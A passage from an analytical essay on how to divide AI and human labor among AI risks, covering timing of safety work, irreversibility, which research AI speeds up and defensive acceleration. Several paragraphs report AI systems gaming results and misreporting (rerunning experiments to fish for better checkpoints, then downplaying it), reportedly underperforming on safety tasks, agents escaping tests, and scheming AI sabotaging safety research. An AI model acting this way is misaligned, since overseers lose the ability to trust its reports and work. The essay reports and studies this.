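Some problems need a large effort once and very little afterwards. Error-correcting codes, for example, largely solved the problem of noisy signals. Others need continuing work, such as computer security, where new systems bring new ways to attack them. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for most technologies to peak and then fall to a lower long-run rate.

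For AI, Cotton-Barratt places the peak in the period of mild to moderate superintelligence. AI about as smart as people would have few ways to take over, while strongly superintelligent AI would arrive after people and AI systems had a lot of practice at making such systems safe. In between, AI may automate capability research much faster than safety research, because capability progress is easier to measure. Cotton-Barratt is not very confident about this, and the argument about practice assumes that people survive long enough to get it.

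If that is roughly right, alignment work is needed most near the end of the window or after it, probably later than the first serious danger from misuse. But the work should start before that, because automating safety research early lowers the later tax, and political groundwork makes it easier for companies and governments to agree to a high one.

Gan estimates the advantage of early safety work in a scenario where AI development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in loss of human control. A developer that takes extra computing power from its customers and spends a constant share on safety reduces the risk to 57.7%. If it spends more of that power early, with the same loss to customers, the risk falls to 51.0%. The best such plan found starts with more than a third of all computing power on safety and drops to the minimum of 5% halfway through capability development,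 even though three quarters of the danger would fall in the second half without the extra safety work.

Early work does well because knowledge gained at the start protects against everything that follows, and because customers lose less while computing power is scarce and the models are weaker. The result also depends on the assumption that a given share of computing power yields as much knowledge early as late. If later models made safety research much more productive, or early findings didn't apply to them, waiting would look better.

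In the two-risk model, these considerations are a reason to spend some of the first six months on alignment research. Some misuse work also has to continue after the date when misuse risk is expected to bind, for as long as the systems are in use, because attackers keep looking for new flaws.

### When to concentrate and when to hedge

Over the whole period, a planner facing several risks has a strong reason to spread labor among all the risks that it can reduce, because a single neglected risk can be enough to close the window. Rao's fighter, who must choose between practising one kick ten thousand times and ten thousand kicks once, is in nearly the opposite position. If only the best kick counts, the fighter should put all the practice into one.

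In the worked example, the planner knows that misuse comes first, puts almost all the early labor into it, and still ends up with a mixed portfolio. Suppose instead that either risk may arrive at month 6, with the other following at month 18, and that the planner learns the order only at month 6, with R and k unchanged. If the planner is certain that misuse comes first, misuse should get 5.5 of the first six units of labor. At 80% confidence it should get only 2.9, or about half, at 60% about 0.6, and below about 54% nothing. Misalignment has twice the R, so being unprepared for it does more damage.

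Hedging is easy to confuse with betting. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends that governments and others hedge by giving early arrival of transformative AI somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, since people are least prepared for it. But he suspects that specialists in AI risk may have gone further and be betting on early arrival, giving too little attention to projects that take years to produce results. A foundation could likewise bet on the order of risks. If it expects misuse first, it might build its whole staff and all its partnerships around misuse and have nothing ready if another risk comes first.

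A planner can also hedge too much. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact as a common planning mistake. Regret is how far a plan falls short of the best one in hindsight. In the example with the uncertain order, the plan with the smallest worst-case regret gives misuse about 1.2 of the first six units, whether misuse has a 55% or a 99% chance of coming first, because the calculation ignores probabilities. Ignoring them may be sensible for a planner with no idea of the order, but it wastes any information the planner does have.

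### If the inputs are guesses

Nobody knows R, k or the dates, so a precise answer such as 5.5 units is largely guesswork. Multiplying the lowest guesses that Cotton-Barratt collected gives 0.12 for the relative value of early work, and multiplying the highest gives 153. *Expert Survey* asked 53 specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of AI safety and security research. Such ratings help to rank areas, but a planner can't convert a tractability rating into a value of k.

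Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the productivity of safety research as unknown and asks how low it could be before a plan becomes impossible. In the paper's scenario, keeping the monthly risk under a fixed limit requires enough safety knowledge to cut the danger by a factor of about 57. Gaining that knowledge would take 17.2 months at the assumed productivity if all computing power went to safety, and the deadline is 30 months. The plan is therefore impossible if true productivity is below 57% (17.2/30) of the assumed figure.

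Planners can use thresholds in the same way when they divide labor. In the worked example, they only need to know whether k for misuse is above 0.03, not its exact value, to decide whether to start.

Moderate errors in estimating labor's effectiveness also add little risk. If labor is half or twice as effective as assumed against both risks, keeping to the 5.5-unit plan adds less than 0.3 percentage points to the total risk, compared with the best plan. In the model of dividing computing power, Gan similarly finds that a fixed rule chosen in advance comes within 0.28 points of the best informed choice among similar rules in all ten cases where safety work doesn't also make AI more capable. When safety work does make AI more capable, the gap can be several points.

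*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios it considers, even if one gives no weight to future generations. This conclusion about total spending is firm despite very uncertain inputs, but it doesn't settle how to divide the money.

Errors about relative effectiveness do more damage. If the planner keeps to the 5.5-unit plan when AI is really a fifth as effective against misuse, the total risk is 14.2%, when 13.0% was possible. Before arguing over whether misuse will arrive in month 5 or month 7, a planner should run small trials in each field to measure how much protection a unit of AI labor provides.

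## Irreversibility as a reason to put one risk ahead of another

The two-risk model counts every closing of the window as the same loss, although people could rebuild after a cyberattack and might never recover from a takeover by a misaligned AI. Some strategists would therefore put permanent losses first, even when other harms are more likely or will come sooner. Their argument has four steps:

1. People can repair some losses afterwards, but not others.
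2. AI labor will be more plentiful later, and the people directing it will know more.
3. Later labor can therefore undo much of the damage from a repairable loss, but none of the damage from a permanent one.
4. Scarce early labor should therefore go to preventing permanent losses.

The last step has a gap, because later labor may also prevent a permanent loss if it hasn't happened by then. The argument still gets something important right about how to compare harms.

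### How repair changes a ranking

Suppose harm A has a 10% chance of happening and would do 100 units of permanent damage. Harm B has a 30% chance and would do 60 units of damage, but later labor worth 5 units could repair 80% of it. (These numbers are invented.) If the planner ignores repair, the expected loss is 10 for A and 18 for B, so preventing B looks much better. With repair, B would leave 12 units of lasting damage plus the 5 units spent on repair, for a total loss of 17 and an expected loss of 5.1. Preventing A is then worth about twice as much as preventing B.

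The planner doesn't need to know the repairable share exactly, because B becomes the better choice again only if people could repair less than about 53% of the damage.

The comparison assumes that the same labor could prevent either harm completely. If it could prevent B for certain but only halve the chance of A, it would save 5.1 on B and 5 on A, so working on A, the permanent harm, would no longer have an advantage.

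### Quasi-option value

In the 1970s, economists found another reason to avoid permanent losses. Once people have given up a choice, they can't use what they learn later to make it.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, imagined an authority deciding whether to keep a virgin redwood forest or open it to logging, without knowing how valuable the forest would be. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

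Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the idea to a choice over two periods. Suppose an authority can clear a forest now and earn 20 from farming this year and 140 later. If the forest is still standing next year, the authority will learn whether it is worth 200 or 40, which are equally likely. The average is 120, less than the farm's 140, so an authority that considers only averages will clear the forest now and collect 160.

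An authority that waits can do better. If the forest turns out to be worth 200, the authority keeps it, and if not, it clears the land and gets 140. The average is 170, which is more than 160, so waiting is worth losing this year's farm income.

Quasi-option value is the value of this learning on condition that the forest is still there. If P is the later value of the forest, D is the later value of the farm, and E stands for the average, then

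quasi-option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

In the example, this is 170 − 140 = 30. It can't be negative, because someone who learns first can always make the same choice as someone who doesn't. It is zero if nothing the authority could learn would change its decision.

Waiting also costs 20 in farm income, so the net gain is only 10. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how the value of learning relates to the net value of preservation. Usage varies, and the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, applies the name to the net gain.

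Evidence on the size of the effect is thin and mixed. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of the average amount people would pay.

A world in which people still control AI resembles the standing forest. Later generations will know more about what to do with it, so losing it would be worse than anyone would estimate from today's best plan. But unlike a forest, which usually survives if left alone, human control of AI may need protective work now to keep the option open. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, calls this attitude "act, then learn", in contrast to "wait and learn".

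But expecting to know more later doesn't always justify doing more now. People who expect to know more can also expect to respond better, which may make it reasonable to take more risk today. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) study how much people should consume of something that may prove harmful while scientists are still learning about it. They find that expected scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only if people's prudence, roughly their tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, is more than twice their aversion to risk. In the standard model, where a single number γ describes aversion to risk and c is consumption, prudence is (γ + 1)/c and risk aversion is γ/c. The condition holds only if γ is below 1, and economists often assume higher values.

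*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favorable to early caution. It finds that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but not when people are very unwilling to move consumption between periods. The classic result is strongest for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to fell a forest. It gives weaker support to a claim that alignment should get, for example, 14 units of labor instead of 12.

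### Permanent losses for humanity

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, applies the idea of permanence to humanity as a whole. He calls a disaster "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it kills or irreversibly cripples them. An existential risk is one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, and terminal for many of the people it persecuted, but endurable for humanity, which could eventually recover.

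Humanity learned to deal with poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics largely by trial and error. That works only if people can try again after a mistake, so they have to get protection against existential risks right without first seeing it fail.

### How reversible each loss would be

A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree, based on whether an effect would fade by itself once people stopped sustaining it and whether people could reverse it if they tried. Nobody has measured either for the main risks from AI, so the reversibility grades here are judgements.

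| Loss | Would it fade by itself? | Could people reverse it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a misaligned AI | Probably not | Only if they could overpower the AI | Permanent |
| Entrenched power | Perhaps, after decades | Only against the rulers' resistance | Possibly permanent |
| Slow loss of human influence | No, it would probably deepen | Yes at first, perhaps not later | Repairable early, permanent late |
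| Engineered pandemic | Usually | They can stop the spread but not bring back the dead | Mostly repairable for civilisation |
| Copied weights | The thief's advantage usually would | They can't be sure of deleting every copy | Permanent act, often temporary harm |
| Software breach | Partly | Yes, except for leaked secrets and any deaths | Mostly repairable |

Takeover is the clearest case of an irreversible risk. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd calls losing control of sufficiently powerful autonomous AI "a mistake that can only be made once". The condition "sufficiently powerful" matters because people were able to stop the agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests in July. Todd points out that if an AI escaped onto the internet today, nobody could track all the computing power it might be using or turn it off quickly, although engineers could design chips that would allow both.

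Such chips would make some losses of control repairable, which can be as valuable as making them less likely. In the example with harms A and B, a one-in-five chance of recovering fully from A would cut its expected damage from 10 to 8, as would reducing the chance of A from 10% to 8%.

The harm from entrenched power depends largely on how long it would last. Every past dictatorship eventually had to deal with dying leaders, disloyal soldiers or rebellious subjects. Todd thinks AI could make power easier to lock in by allowing constant surveillance of everyone and a robotic army loyal to one ruler. The fall of earlier regimes is therefore only weak evidence that an AI-backed one would fall too.

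Slow loss of human influence is harder to grade, because each step may be easy to reverse. In Bostrom's classification it would be a "whimper", in which a civilisation gradually but irrevocably loses nearly everything that people value. Momentum could make the loss permanent without anyone choosing it. Sunstein discusses a court opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, which warned that officials are reluctant to tear down projects they have already built. Similarly, a government that had let AI run its tax system for ten years might have the legal right to take the work back but no staff who knew how to do it. A little early labor on measuring such dependence could be very valuable, since people can reverse it only if they notice it in time.

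Todd argues that enough protective equipment, cleaner air and other measures would make a pandemic begin to die out by bringing the number of people each patient infects below one. The main exception is an agent that persists in the environment, such as mirror life, a hypothetical kind of organism whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones. Even without such an agent, a pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people before it ended, so humanity's ability to recover would be a bad reason to neglect the risk. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) sensibly proposes separate precautionary principles for irreversible harm and for catastrophic harm.

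Theft of model weights is nearly the opposite case, because it can't be undone but often does only temporary harm. If free models keep catching up within about six months, the stolen model soon stops giving the thief much of an advantage. The advantage could last if the thief used those months to automate its own research. Todd adds that easy theft would leave little time for safety measures, and a developer can't recover that time by improving its security later.

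IFP proposes a similar standard for policy, in which near-term measures would target only AI development that could lead to "serious and irreversible harms". That standard is meant for deciding what the government should restrain, so it doesn't settle how a foundation should divide its labor. IFP also recommends investing in cybersecurity, even though most breaches can be repaired. Better software security easily meets IFP's other standard, that measures should cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research never takes off.

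### Two objections from environmental law

Sunstein objects that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis can never use that afternoon for work. In most cases it is more useful to ask how hard it would be to restore what people lost, which is a matter of degree. Permanence makes a serious harm worse, but it isn't a sufficient reason for precaution, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent and hardly matters.

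This is a good objection to sorting risks into two boxes and always choosing the permanent ones. It weakens the comparison of A and B much less, because that comparison depends on how much of the damage people can repair and what the repair would take. But it does mean that a planner who calls a risk irreversible still has to estimate its size and probability.

Sunstein also describes a second meaning of irreversibility, the loss of something unique and irreplaceable, such as a species. Human control over the future may be irreplaceable in this way, but people routinely make tradeoffs involving irreplaceable things rather than treating them all as infinitely valuable. A planner can accept that no sum of money would make up for losing control of AI and still refuse to devote all available research labor to a tiny reduction in that risk.

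The other objection is that precautions can be irreversible too. Sunstein gives the example of cutting fossil fuel use, which may lead to more nuclear power and so to different permanent risks. The money spent on new equipment also can't be recovered. Economists therefore disagree about whether uncertainty and irreversibility call for spending more or less on climate change now.

AI planners have the same problem. Labor spent on one risk can't be spent on another, and some projects could themselves do permanent damage. Biodefence researchers can't take back a published finding that turns out to help attackers. A new agency with the power to block AI models might help a government entrench itself. Todd warns that putting all leading AI development into a single project could give it undue power and leave no backup if it went wrong.

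The planner should count these losses the same way as the ones it is trying to prevent. If preventing A carried a 5% chance of causing another permanent loss worth 100, the work would save a net 5 instead of 10. Preventing B, which saves 5.1, would then be slightly better.

Keeping options open is also not always the right goal. Sunstein mentions Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would make a bad choice when he heard the Sirens. A developer that doesn't trust itself to slow down under commercial pressure may want to give up the choice of whether to do so in advance, for example by giving an outside body the power to shut down its training runs.

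### When a repairable risk should still come first

Repair requires people, computers and a working economy, and the first disaster may destroy some of them. In the comparison of A and B, the planner assumed that the repair would always work. Let q be the probability that the ability to repair survives B. The expected cost of B is then

0.3 × (17q + 60(1 − q))

This is greater than 10 whenever q is below about 62%, so even a fairly high chance of recovery isn't enough to put B second. The chance of recovery depends heavily on which systems an attacker breaks into. A company can usually restore its billing records from backups, but if an attack shut down a large part of the power grid for months, engineers would have to repair it without the computers and communications they normally rely on.

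Even a planner who cares only about permanent losses may have reason to prevent repairable ones. Suppose B has a 30% chance of closing the window for a year, and the interruption would raise the chance of permanent loss from 10% to 20% because alignment research would stop. The overall chance is then 13%, and preventing B would lower it by 3 percentage points. If the same labor spent directly on alignment would remove a fifth of the risk, or 2.6 points, the planner would do better to prevent B, even without counting B's direct damage.

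A disaster that interrupts research makes a permanent loss more likely only if it slows protective research more than it slows dangerous AI development. A blackout that stopped every data center would delay both, so it might barely change the chance of eventual takeover. A government order that kept the best models from outside researchers while developers went on training new ones would be much worse. Governments might also demand stronger controls in the first few months after such a disaster, which could reduce the later danger.

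A repairable harm can also deserve the early labor because it comes first, as in the two-risk model. Suppose B would strike at the end of this year and A at the end of next year, and the planner has one unit of labor each year, which is enough to prevent either harm. The planner should then prevent B first and A second.

If preventing A takes two years of work, both units should instead go to A, because neglecting B causes a loss of 5.1 and neglecting A causes a loss of 10. Permanence therefore most affects how early labor should be allocated when protection against the permanent loss takes a long time to put in place.

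## Which protective work AI does well, and which must start early

The two-risk model used a single number, k, for how much a unit of labor reduces a risk. In practice, k depends largely on how quickly someone can check the results and how much of the work is physical. Whether the work helps also depends on its delivery time, from starting a project to having the protection in place. A planner who considers only the size of each danger can spend the whole window on work that arrives too late.

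An agent that can quickly test its own work can try a hundred approaches and keep the best one, and a developer can use the same test to train the next model. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that this is one reason AI is so good at programming, since it is very hard to fake whether code runs. People can also judge a written plan within minutes, so developers can train AI to write plans that people like. It is much harder to train AI to manage thousands of people and robots through a year of carrying out the plan, because the result comes so late.

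Physical work sets a minimum delivery time. Suppose misuse would close the window in month 6, as in the worked example, and the protection is a stockpile that takes four months to design and eight to manufacture. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the project takes 8.4 months instead of 12, still too late. Even with instant design, manufacturing would take eight months, so someone has to place the orders at least two months before the window opens.

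### Wehner's forecast

Jan Wehner spent about a week studying which research AI will speed up first. He forecast that most areas of capabilities research will get a tenfold speedup before most areas of safety research do. A tenfold speedup means that a field makes as much progress in one year as it would in ten years with current tools. Wehner predicts only the order, and expects it to be the same for any speedup between 2 and 30 times.

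Wehner rated five areas of each kind from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher number means that AI can speed up the area more easily. The quality of feedback and the extent to which labor rather than computing power limits progress each have a weight of 2.5. The balance of engineering and insight has a weight of 1.5, and the length of tasks has a weight of 1.0. The other weights are much smaller: 0.5 for commercial incentive, 0.4 for the risk that a scheming AI sabotages the work, and 0.2 for the supply of training data. The ratings average Wehner's judgement with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, with extra weight on his.

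| Area | Kind | Feedback | Limited by labor | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through tasks) | Capabilities | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capabilities | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Post-training | Capabilities | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
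| AI control (getting safe work from AI that may be misaligned) | Safety | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | Safety | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Pre-training methods | Capabilities | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily judge) | Safety | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

Capabilities research averages 6.4 and safety research 5.2. Pre-training is the exception among capabilities areas because its experiments need so much computing power that extra labor helps little. Among the safety areas, Wehner considers AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities most likely to speed up, since both involve a lot of engineering and companies have some interest in them. Alignment theory comes last because it depends on insight and its progress is hard to judge.

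The result depends on the feedback factor, without which the two averages would be nearly tied at 6.0 and 5.9. But doubling the weight on whether labor or computing power limits progress would also produce a near tie, so the forecast is sensitive to the weights, as Wehner says himself. The scores also don't measure how far behind safety research would be, so a gap of 1.2 points might mean two months or two years.

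One reader objected that the AI doing the research may well not be scheming, in which case alignment research might keep up with capabilities research. Wehner replied that his conclusion would hold even without the scheming factor, and it does, with averages of 6.3 and 5.4.

The same reader expected capabilities research to become harder to check as AI improves. If a model can do tasks that take a week, testing it on them also takes a week, while many alignment experiments would still run in minutes or hours. Long tests wouldn't slow work on efficiency, where researchers hold the model's abilities constant, or pre-training, which already has a good quick measure. In the other areas, researchers would need a quicker substitute. This argument, on which Wehner was willing to defer, is probably the best reason to expect a smaller gap than the scores suggest.

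Another reader, Ben West, suggested asking whether an area can use large amounts of mediocre work. A control researcher testing a monitor can learn from thousands of examples of an AI hiding a flaw in code, even if the tricks would fool only amateurs, but a thousand mediocre ideas for improving pre-training would probably help very little. Wehner agreed, and thought this criterion would favor data generation, AI control and perhaps tests for dangerous capabilities.

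### Skills that fade with distance from software

Wehner compares alignment research with the work of building better AI. A planner also has to compare it with biodefence and diplomacy, and alignment looks much better suited to AI than either of those. Cotra expects AI to be less useful the further a task is from machine learning and software engineering. A lot of safety research is much like machine learning research, and Cotra's friends who do it already get large speedups from AI. Cotra gets much less help from AI with making grant decisions and writing emails about them, and worries that AI may not be very good at negotiation, policy design or moral philosophy when people need it to be.

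Sabotage is a weaker reason to prefer one kind of protective work over another. Wehner's ratings are based on the assumption that a scheming AI would undermine safety research far more than capabilities research. Cotra points out that such an AI would also have reasons to do biodefence badly, for example to be able to threaten people with a virus later. Moving labor from alignment to biodefence therefore doesn't avoid the problem. The concern has some empirical basis, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If a model does that deliberately, a planner who measures only its output will underestimate what the labor could achieve.

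Cotra concludes that people working today should specialise in whatever AI will find hardest later. The main candidates are physical projects with long lead times, such as stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment. AI may be able to help design a dangerous virus well before it can help much with building these stockpiles.

Cotra would fill the gaps in AI's skills during crunch time by having AI help train a specialised biodefence model, for instance, or build better tools around it. Cotra thinks it might even be worth letting capabilities advance a little further if developers can steer them toward protective skills without making the AI uncontrollable.

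Improving AI's skills takes time, so it helps more with later risks than with the first one. Suppose three months of this work would triple the value of AI labor in some field. For a risk in month 12, the planner would get nine months of labor at triple value, equivalent to 27 ordinary months instead of 12. For a risk in month 4, the planner would get the equivalent of three months instead of four, and would do better to use the AI as it is. To train a skill, developers also need a way to tell good answers from bad ones, which negotiation and moral philosophy lack. Better skills also can't replace factories that people haven't built.

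### What recent tests found

The clearest speedups come from work where progress is easy to measure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task. Because it compared Fable 5 with an older model, the speedup over working without AI could be larger.

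*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* shows how quickly the benefit can shrink when checking gets slower. The author, who works on a method for breaking a neural network into understandable parts, estimated that better tools alone could speed up the research 3 to 5 times compared with a year before. Two months later, the estimate for the same line of research was 1.5 to 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so experiments that had finished within an hour now took more than three, and the results were harder to interpret. Much of alignment research will probably have to move to real models too, because people need methods that work on real systems.

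A numerical score isn't enough by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each. Each model had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. Sol achieved at most 15% of the paper's improvement, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved none. People had to check every result. Both models repeated nearly identical runs so that luck would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

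Post-training, which this experiment covered, has one of the higher scores in Wehner's table, so a high score doesn't mean that AI can do the research alone. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tentatively reaches a similar conclusion.

Epoch has also tested whether AI can do its own staff's jobs. For the first round, published in October, it gave six models 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, data center research and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got about the same context as a new employee, one attempt at each task and no human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models averaged 65% of what Epoch requires of a human employee. These two models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In a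 pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

Epoch published a second round in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two score nearly the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a planner can't choose a model for protective research from benchmarks alone. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a reason to doubt that AI can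 take over the checking.

The tests support Cotra's view that AI's skills are uneven, but the gaps are closing fast. The best average in Epoch's tests rose by 17 points in less than six weeks, if the two rounds are comparable. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and audio, mostly far from machine learning. When the center first released this test, the best agent did 2.5% of the projects as well as a paid professional, while Fable 5 has since done 15.8%. A planner should therefore repeat small trials in each field every few months, and keep people in charge of judging the results.

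### The four portfolios compared

The table applies these considerations to the four portfolios and splits misuse in two because software and biology are so different. The entries are rough judgements based on what the work involves, and the delivery times are the least certain.

| Portfolio | Ease of checking | Physical dependence | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: cyber hardening | High for a single flaw, lower for a whole system | Low, except for old equipment | Days to write a fix, often months to install it everywhere |
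| Misuse: biodefence | Low, since many results need laboratory or human trials | High | Months to years |
| Weight theft: security of AI developers | Medium, since testers can try to break in but can't prove that nobody could | Medium, because of hardware, buildings and staff | Weeks for software, a year or more for new hardware |
| Structural disruption: governance capacity | Low, since success depends on how people and governments behave | Low, but people must negotiate and decide | Days for a draft, months to years for a law or treaty |
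| Misalignment: alignment research | High for some experiments, low for whether a method will work on more capable AI | Low, apart from computing power | Days to months for an experiment, unknown for a full solution |

AI labor looks most immediately useful for cyber hardening and for alignment experiments with clear measures of success. A late start would harm biodefence and governance most. A treaty doesn't require building factories, but drafting it faster does little to shorten the months governments spend debating it.

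Suppose a foundation expects an engineered pandemic to bind first, and its trials show that AI is poor at reducing that risk. In the two-risk model, misuse got no labor when AI was only a fifth as effective against it, but that result applies only to AI labor. The foundation should still direct money and staff to the pandemic risk early, before the window opens if possible, to buy equipment and negotiate with manufacturers. The AI agents can do any design and analysis that is delaying the physical work, then move to software flaws or alignment experiments.

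If nobody started early enough, pacing may be the best option left. In the stockpile example, AI-assisted design and manufacturing took 8.4 months and the danger came in month 6. Slowing AI progress enough to move the danger to month 9 would let the project finish in time, which no amount of additional research labor could do. This works only if the danger depends on AI that developers haven't released yet. If attackers can already download a good enough model, slowing the leading companies won't delay them.

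Some of the preparation for AI labor must start early too. Wehner recommends that people write detailed research proposals now, build tools that new models can plug into, and turn vague safety questions into experiments with measurable results. He also suggests that a developer spend a month using each new model for safety research before using it to improve capabilities. A planner in biodefence or governance could likewise work out in advance which tasks AI can do and how people will recognise a good answer.

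## The argument for speeding up defensive technology

Some protections take so long to deliver that people have to start on them before the danger is visible. Defensive acceleration turns this into a general strategy of speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers. Air filters that remove viruses, for example, protect everyone in a building, and nobody can use them to start a pandemic.

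Defensive acceleration differs from both general acceleration and restricting access. Supporters of general acceleration, many of whom call themselves effective accelerationists or e/acc, want faster technological progress in almost every field. Governments or companies that restrict access try to keep a dangerous capability out of most people's hands, for example by guarding model weights or tracking advanced chips. Defensive acceleration is mainly a plan in case attackers get the capability anyway. A government can restrict access and speed up defenses at the same time, and several supporters of defensive acceleration want it to.

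### From Bostrom to d/acc

The idea dates back at least to China's Warring States era. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes the Mohists, a school of thinkers who tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states. They also taught cities how to withstand a siege, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

The modern version comes from Bostrom, who called it differential technological development. The forum introduction *Differential technological development* quotes his proposal to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and to accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks. Bostrom also conjectured that unless research more or less stops, people will eventually acquire every important capability that technology can provide. A dangerous technology would then arrive eventually, but people could still influence what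 arrives before it. Sandberg points out that people could have invented vaccines before they started crossing oceans, which would have prevented huge epidemics in the Americas.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned this into a method for governments, funders and companies. They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, as locking codes do for nuclear weapons. Defensive technology leaves it unchanged but limits the harm, as vaccines do with viruses. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does compared with coal. By this classification, alignment research is safety technology and a well-patched power grid is defensive technology. The method works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. The researchers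 find that both are sometimes possible.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the idea a political argument and a catchier name, d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. Buterin thinks people stay free more easily where defence is easy, and gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive while its cantons kept a lot of power. Secure computers could have a similar effect, because a government that isn't worried about hackers has less reason to spy on everyone.

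Buterin therefore wants defences that work without a trusted group in charge. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he warns that such a group is often a source of risk itself. This matters for a portfolio that covers structural disruption as well as misuse, because a system for watching everyone who buys laboratory equipment might prevent an attack but could also help a government entrench itself.

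### The argument in four steps

Put together, these writers' case for spending AI research labor on defence runs roughly as follows:

1. Dangerous AI capabilities spread until people who would misuse them have them.
2. Restrictions on access delay the spread but don't stop it.
3. Some technologies help defenders more than attackers.
4. Labor directed at those technologies can bring them into use early enough to prevent serious harm.

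A planner should then use whatever delay there is to build defences. The argument is much stronger for some dangers than for others.

### How long restrictions last

Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why AI capabilities are so hard to contain. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so a government could track the few companies that can afford it. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Anyone trying to stop terrorists from making smallpox with AI has to restrict a fixed level of ability, so they have to watch more people every year.

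Rules can become outdated just as fast. Buterin gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that mainly covered models costing more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a top-quality model for about $6 million.

Some bans work, though none that Sandberg examines was watertight. Sandberg finds that bans tend to succeed when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them, and interest in such weapons has stayed low. The US government's attempt to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s largely failed because anyone could copy the code.

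Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging case of limiting a dangerous technology's spread. Fist, Burga and Hwang recall in *Preparing for Launch* that John F. Kennedy warned in 1960 of 10, 15 or 20 nuclear-armed countries by the end of 1964. Only France and China acquired nuclear weapons in those years, and four more countries have done so since. But inspectors could concentrate on enriched uranium, which is hard to make, and a downloaded AI model has no equivalent. Even with uranium to track, limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out.

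Restrictions also hinder defenders. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, note that limiting which AI systems people can get blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones, and becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They recommend adapting society as well, so that a capability does less harm once it has spread.

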